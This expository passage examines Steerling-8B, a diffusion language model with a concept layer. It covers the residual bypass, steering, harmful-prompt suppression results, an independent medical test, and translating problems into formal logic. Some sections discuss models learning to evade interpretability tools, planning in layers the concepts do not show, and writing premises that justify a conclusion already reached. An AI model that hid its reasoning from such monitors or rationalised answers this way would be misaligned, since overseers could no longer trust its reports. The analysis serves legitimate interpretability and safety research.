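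The concepts' subject matter is more important for safety. About 33,600 of them are topics, and 38% of the library belongs to science and mathematics. About 80 others describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only eight concern alignment. A reader can learn from the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" that an answer is about renting, but the concept would be just as active if the answer were false. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the library mostly describes the content of texts and expect later versions to improve on it.

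### Splitting up the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of blank positions and fills in several at a time, instead of always writing the next token. For each position, 32 ordinary neural layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Most language models compute their token scores directly from h. Steerling-8B first writes it as a sum of three parts:

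h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from the labelled concepts. Each has a value between 0 and 1, showing how strongly the model detects it, and a learned vector. The model multiplies each vector by its value and adds up the results. The unknown part, û, works in the same way but uses 101,196 unlabelled concepts, three times as many as the labelled ones. The residual, ε, is everything the other two parts miss:

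ε = h − k̂ − û

In the final version, only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones count at each position.

Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of each token y splits up exactly as well:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the list of output weights for that token. The first two terms split into one contribution per concept. For example, when someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" were among the labelled concepts that contributed most to part of the answer.

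Training combines four losses:

- The language-modelling loss penalises wrong guesses about the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss penalises wrong guesses about which labelled concepts a chunk contains.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever is left of h after subtracting the true labelled concepts.
- The independence loss discourages the unlabelled concepts from repeating information in the labelled ones.

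The concept labels apply to whole chunks, so the model first combines a concept's values for individual tokens, using the same formula as for the dashcam model's chance of stopping. One high value anywhere in the chunk makes the combined value high. For example, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give about 0.93. The model therefore learns that a passage is about renting, but this loss doesn't train it to respond at the word "landlord" rather than at the next comma.

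The researchers also fed the true concept labels to the output layer, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. The layer always received them at first, and half the time by the midpoint of the main training run. By the end of a shorter second stage, it received only the model's own values. In tests on smaller models, phasing out the true labels completely during the main run lowered the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

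### What the exact sum implies

Substituting the definition of the residual into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

So the output layer receives exactly the same hidden state as it would without the concept layer. The concept layer accounts for the information in the hidden state but doesn't restrict it.

The model would write the same words even if its concept detectors were broken. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 4, made up of 1 from the labelled concepts, 2.5 from the unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the residual. If every detector for a labelled concept failed and supplied 0, the residual would rise to 1.5 and the total would still be 4. By contrast, a dashcam model that relied only on its two concepts would drive badly if their detectors broke.

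Because the residual is calculated by subtraction, recalculating it after someone changes a concept value cancels the change. The change takes effect only if the software keeps the old residual, and the edit then amounts to adding a vector to the original hidden state.

During training, the sum doesn't always equal h, because the researchers randomly drop out some of the residual and sometimes substitute true labels. This favors putting useful information into the concept parts, but nothing enforces this once the model is in use.

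*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design that left the residual out of the sum, so that only the labelled and unlabelled concepts reached the output layer. The later work tested both versions on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the error in predicting text was higher from the start of training and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The researchers called this a large and persistent penalty and kept the residual.

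This result is surprising because Ismail and colleagues had found hardly any loss of performance with the stricter design. One possible explanation is that the later models compress the unlabelled concepts' vectors to save memory, which makes them rely more on the residual.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. This seems to be the opposite of the smaller model's result, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because the finished model had learned with a residual that was sometimes incomplete, whereas the smaller model had to learn without one. Multiple-choice tests may also miss damage that would show up in longer texts. If the effect is also small in general use, Guide Labs could remove the residual permanently and have a much stronger safety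 argument.

Even then, information could bypass the labelled concepts in two ways. First, the reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to carry whatever the labelled ones leave out, so they act as a second residual channel. Second, the concept layer comes after all 32 ordinary layers, which pass information between positions in the text without using the concepts. The model could develop a plan in those layers, and the concept layer would only show what contributed to each word.

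### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each score comes from the concept layer rather than the residual:

concept share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average for the finished model is 0.876. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and the researchers give no separate figure for the labelled ones. It also uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count. Three invented cases show how different models could get almost the same result:

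| Labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Residual | Token's score | Concept share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.875 |
| 3.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

In the second case the named concepts contribute almost nothing, and in the third the residual determines the whole score. There is indirect evidence that the unlabelled concepts contribute substantially. In a test on smaller models, compressing only the unlabelled concepts' vectors lowered the concept share from about 0.90 to 0.80. Guide Labs could easily calculate the share of the labelled concepts alone, which is what a safety engineer would most want to know.

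People can try to name the unlabelled concepts after training by looking at the tokens they promote. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence scale from 0 to 1, most unlabelled concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, and most labelled ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated both kinds similarly clear. The unlabelled concepts are therefore more readable than an ordinary residual, but nobody can write a rule about one before the model has learned it.

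A language model rated how well each labelled concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs also reports that its model detects labelled concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, which means that a text containing a concept gets a higher value for it than a text without it about 96% of the time. Even with this AUC, most detections of a rare concept can be false. A detector with this score might catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If a concept occurs in one chunk out of 1,000, that detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for every correct detection.

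The concepts also overlap, because 33,732 vectors can't all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the compressed vectors of the 101,196 unlabelled concepts share only 256 dimensions. Changing one concept will therefore usually affect some of the tokens that belong to others. Madsen and colleagues write that the design sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own vector. This saves researchers from searching for the vectors, but it doesn't prevent the overlap.

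### Capability and scaling

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average score on seven standard tests was 51.6%, about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It did better than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Steerling-8B's score is respectable for the computing power used, but the other models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current frontier models are far more capable than any of them.

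The researchers also trained many small models with and without the concept layer to see whether its overhead grows with scale. They conclude that the overhead is small and fixed. The layer holds about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, because the library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows.

They then used the trends in the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results. R² is the proportion of the variation among the small models that each trend accounts for.

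| Measure | Predicted | Actual | R² of the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in predicting text (lower is better) | 2.61 | 2.72 | – |
| Concept share | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.52 |
| Match between names and tokens, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 0.64 |
| Overlap of labelled and unlabelled parts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 | 0.73 |

These predictions are fairly close, considering that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of the small concept models. But the trend for concept share explains only about half of the variation, and the residual's actual share was 12.4%, about one and a half times the predicted 8.1%. More training also made one measure worse. The overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts rose sharply in the final third of the main training run, and the researchers had to reduce it in the second stage.

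The claim of a fixed penalty has weaker support. Madsen and colleagues say their results cover three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the small concept models span a factor of only about 30, and there is no ordinary model of Steerling-8B's size trained on the same data. Some of the fitted trends also imply, implausibly, that with unlimited computing power, models with a concept layer would predict text considerably better than models without one. The researchers explain that the huge library holds back the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

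A layer that passes on the original hidden state unchanged should also reduce performance only slightly, so a small reduction is little evidence of how much a strict bottleneck would reduce performance in a large language model.

### Steering and suppression

People can push Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state. Guide Labs does this at every position that the model hasn't yet filled in, and in several of the ordinary layers before the concept layer:

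h ← h + γe

Here e is the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, and γ is the strength. The layers after the injection can react to it in complicated ways, so knowing the exact sum isn't enough to predict the text, whereas anyone can calculate the dashcam model's new decision after setting "red light" to 0.

To suppress a concept, the software subtracts the vector in those layers and also lowers the scores of only the tokens that the concept promotes. When the researchers subtracted a concept about publishing without this restriction, the scores of publishing words fell, but those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept had been lowering them.

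*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested steering with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept and how well they were written. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. So steering works, though many of the steered texts must have expressed the concept weakly or not at all.

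A simple alternative to steering is to put the concept's name and description in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues compared the two methods after the main training run. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly (1.07 against 0.91), but prompting produced much better writing (1.59 against 0.97). About a third of the concepts didn't respond to steering at any strength. The researchers therefore added training in which they injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for detecting them and for using words typical of them. This raised the steering scores to 1.25 for concepts and 1.06 for quality. But because the response to steering is now partly trained, it is weaker evidence that the model uses a concept the same way without steering.

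The main safety result comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The company gave the model prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, and compared its normal answers with its answers under concept control. One technique suppressed the concepts behind a harmful answer. Another copied the concept values of the sentence "I cannot help with that" and applied them to the harmful prompt. Together they reduced the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this reduction was larger than the one from fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples.

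That is a large reduction for a method that needs no retraining, but nearly three in ten prompts still succeeded. Imposing a refusal also requires that something first recognise the prompt as harmful. The announcement gives no figure for how often the same controls would make the model refuse harmless requests, which makes the result hard to compare with ordinary safety training. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

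### Training a model to look interpretable

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trains the model on the same kind of signal that people use to inspect it, which critics call "the most forbidden technique". If developers penalise a model whenever an interpretability tool finds something bad, the model may learn to hide it from the tool, and the developers can no longer rely on the tool to detect it. The post argues that Steerling-8B could likewise look interpretable while its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

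Madsen and colleagues don't answer the post directly, but their definition of an interpretable model addresses the problem. It has five conditions:

1. The concepts take part in computing the output.
2. The stated contributions predict what happens when someone changes a concept.
3. The changes resemble conditions that the model met in training.
4. The names accurately describe what the concepts encode.
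5. The concepts account for enough of the prediction.

The first two conditions answer the literal objection. With the residual held fixed, removing a concept from the final sum changes each token's score by exactly the stated amount. But any vector v would pass this test, even a random one, because

h = v + (h − v)

and removing v always changes the score by v·W_y. The arithmetic guarantees the causal effect, so it can't show that the concept is meaningful.

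Most of the argument therefore depends on the last two conditions. Madsen and colleagues accept that a concept named "sports" might also encode gender, in which case its name would be incomplete even though its contribution was correct. Their concept share doesn't show whether named concepts meet the fifth condition, because it also includes unlabelled ones.

The match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes had reached 3.73 out of 5 before the steering training began, even though no loss in the main training run directly rewarded this match. This suggests that the model learned something real about what the concepts mean. But it doesn't show that the concepts would reveal deception, which critics of the technique worry about most. To test that, researchers could train a version of the model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether people could identify the goal from the model's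 concepts.

### An independent test

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use Steerling-8B's concepts to correct dangerous mistakes. The model read 400 descriptions of patients and had to recognise the 144 who were in danger, for example from an overdose or a severe allergic reaction. It found only 51 of them.

The researchers then looked for the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger and overwrote their values. They tried several settings and repeated the test with randomly chosen concepts. They also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The table shows results for 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor for Steerling-8B, and for all 144 dangerous cases for Qwen.

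| Model and method | Missed dangers corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B, danger-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering along one learned direction | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B originally recognised 47 of the 132 dangers. It recognised 39 after the researchers changed the relevant concepts and 44 after they changed random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Strangely, the best setting for the danger-related concepts was off.

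This is a bad result for the claim that editing concepts corrects mistakes, but it has limits. Unlike the Qwen model, the February release of Steerling-8B was not trained to follow instructions, so it may have been poorly suited to the task. The researchers changed values only in the concept layer, whereas Guide Labs also adds vectors in earlier layers. They also describe the library as medical, although only about 8% of its concepts belong to medicine. The original answers were randomly sampled, so some would probably have changed without any edits.

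Qwen's hidden states contained enough information for a simple probe to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 98.2%), yet the model itself recognised only 65 of the 144 dangers. Even the best steering method left three quarters of the missed dangers uncorrected. Yang cites the study as evidence that a single concept layer can't be used to trace a language model's bad output back to the computation responsible.

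### Translating problems into logic

A language model can also write the symbols itself by translating a question into formulas for a solver. If the solver's output is used as the final answer, the formulas are a real bottleneck, because there is no residual to bypass them.

The weak point is the translation. Suppose a shop's policy says, "We give refunds only if the item comes back within 30 days." The correct formula is

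refund → returned within 30 days

A language model might reverse it:

returned within 30 days → refund

Now a customer returns a badly damaged coat after ten days. With the correct formula, the solver can't conclude that the shop owes a refund, since returning an item on time is necessary but may not be sufficient. The solver can validly prove that the shop owes one if it is given the reversed formula, but that formula misstates the shop's policy.

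Some translation errors are much easier to notice than others:

| Error | Example | What the solver does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken syntax | A missing bracket | Rejects the formula |
| Missing background fact | Nothing says that 10 is less than 30 | Fails to find a proof |
| Inconsistent names | "returned" in one formula, "sent_back" in another | Treats them as unrelated |
| Reversed or altered rule | "If" instead of "only if" | Gives a confident wrong answer |
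| Conclusion written as a fact | "refund" appears among the premises | "Proves" what the model had already decided |

A language model can usually repair broken syntax after reading the solver's error message, but a reversed rule produces no error message. The model can also solve the problem in its hidden layers and then write premises that produce its answer, so that the solver only confirms it. Developers can prevent the simplest version of this by fixing the list of allowed symbols and banning the conclusion from the premises, though the model could still choose other premises that lead to the same answer.

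Errors also add up over long documents. At 98% accuracy per sentence, a model with independent errors would get a whole 20-sentence policy right only about 67% of the time.

The solver can help check the translation. The model translates the same sentence twice, and the solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. For the two refund formulas, it would find a situation where a customer returns an item on time and gets no refund. An employee who knows the policy but can't read logic could say whether that is allowed. This check fails if the model makes the same mistake both times, so it would be better to use two different models or have a person write one of the translations.

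A system can also match symbols less strictly. Yang discusses NLProlog, which builds proofs from visible steps but uses a neural measure of text similarity within them. Such a system could recognise that "returned" and "sent back" mean the same thing. It could also wrongly match "returned" with "exchanged", and nobody could tell why from the similarity score.

The translation method suits problems whose rules people have already written down, such as refund policies, benefit claims and traffic law. Someone can write these rules as formulas and check them once, so the language model only has to translate the facts of each case. The method is much less useful for summarising a letter or advising someone on a difficult conversation, because no set of formulas determines the right answer. Steerling-8B can write about such things, but without a strict bottleneck.
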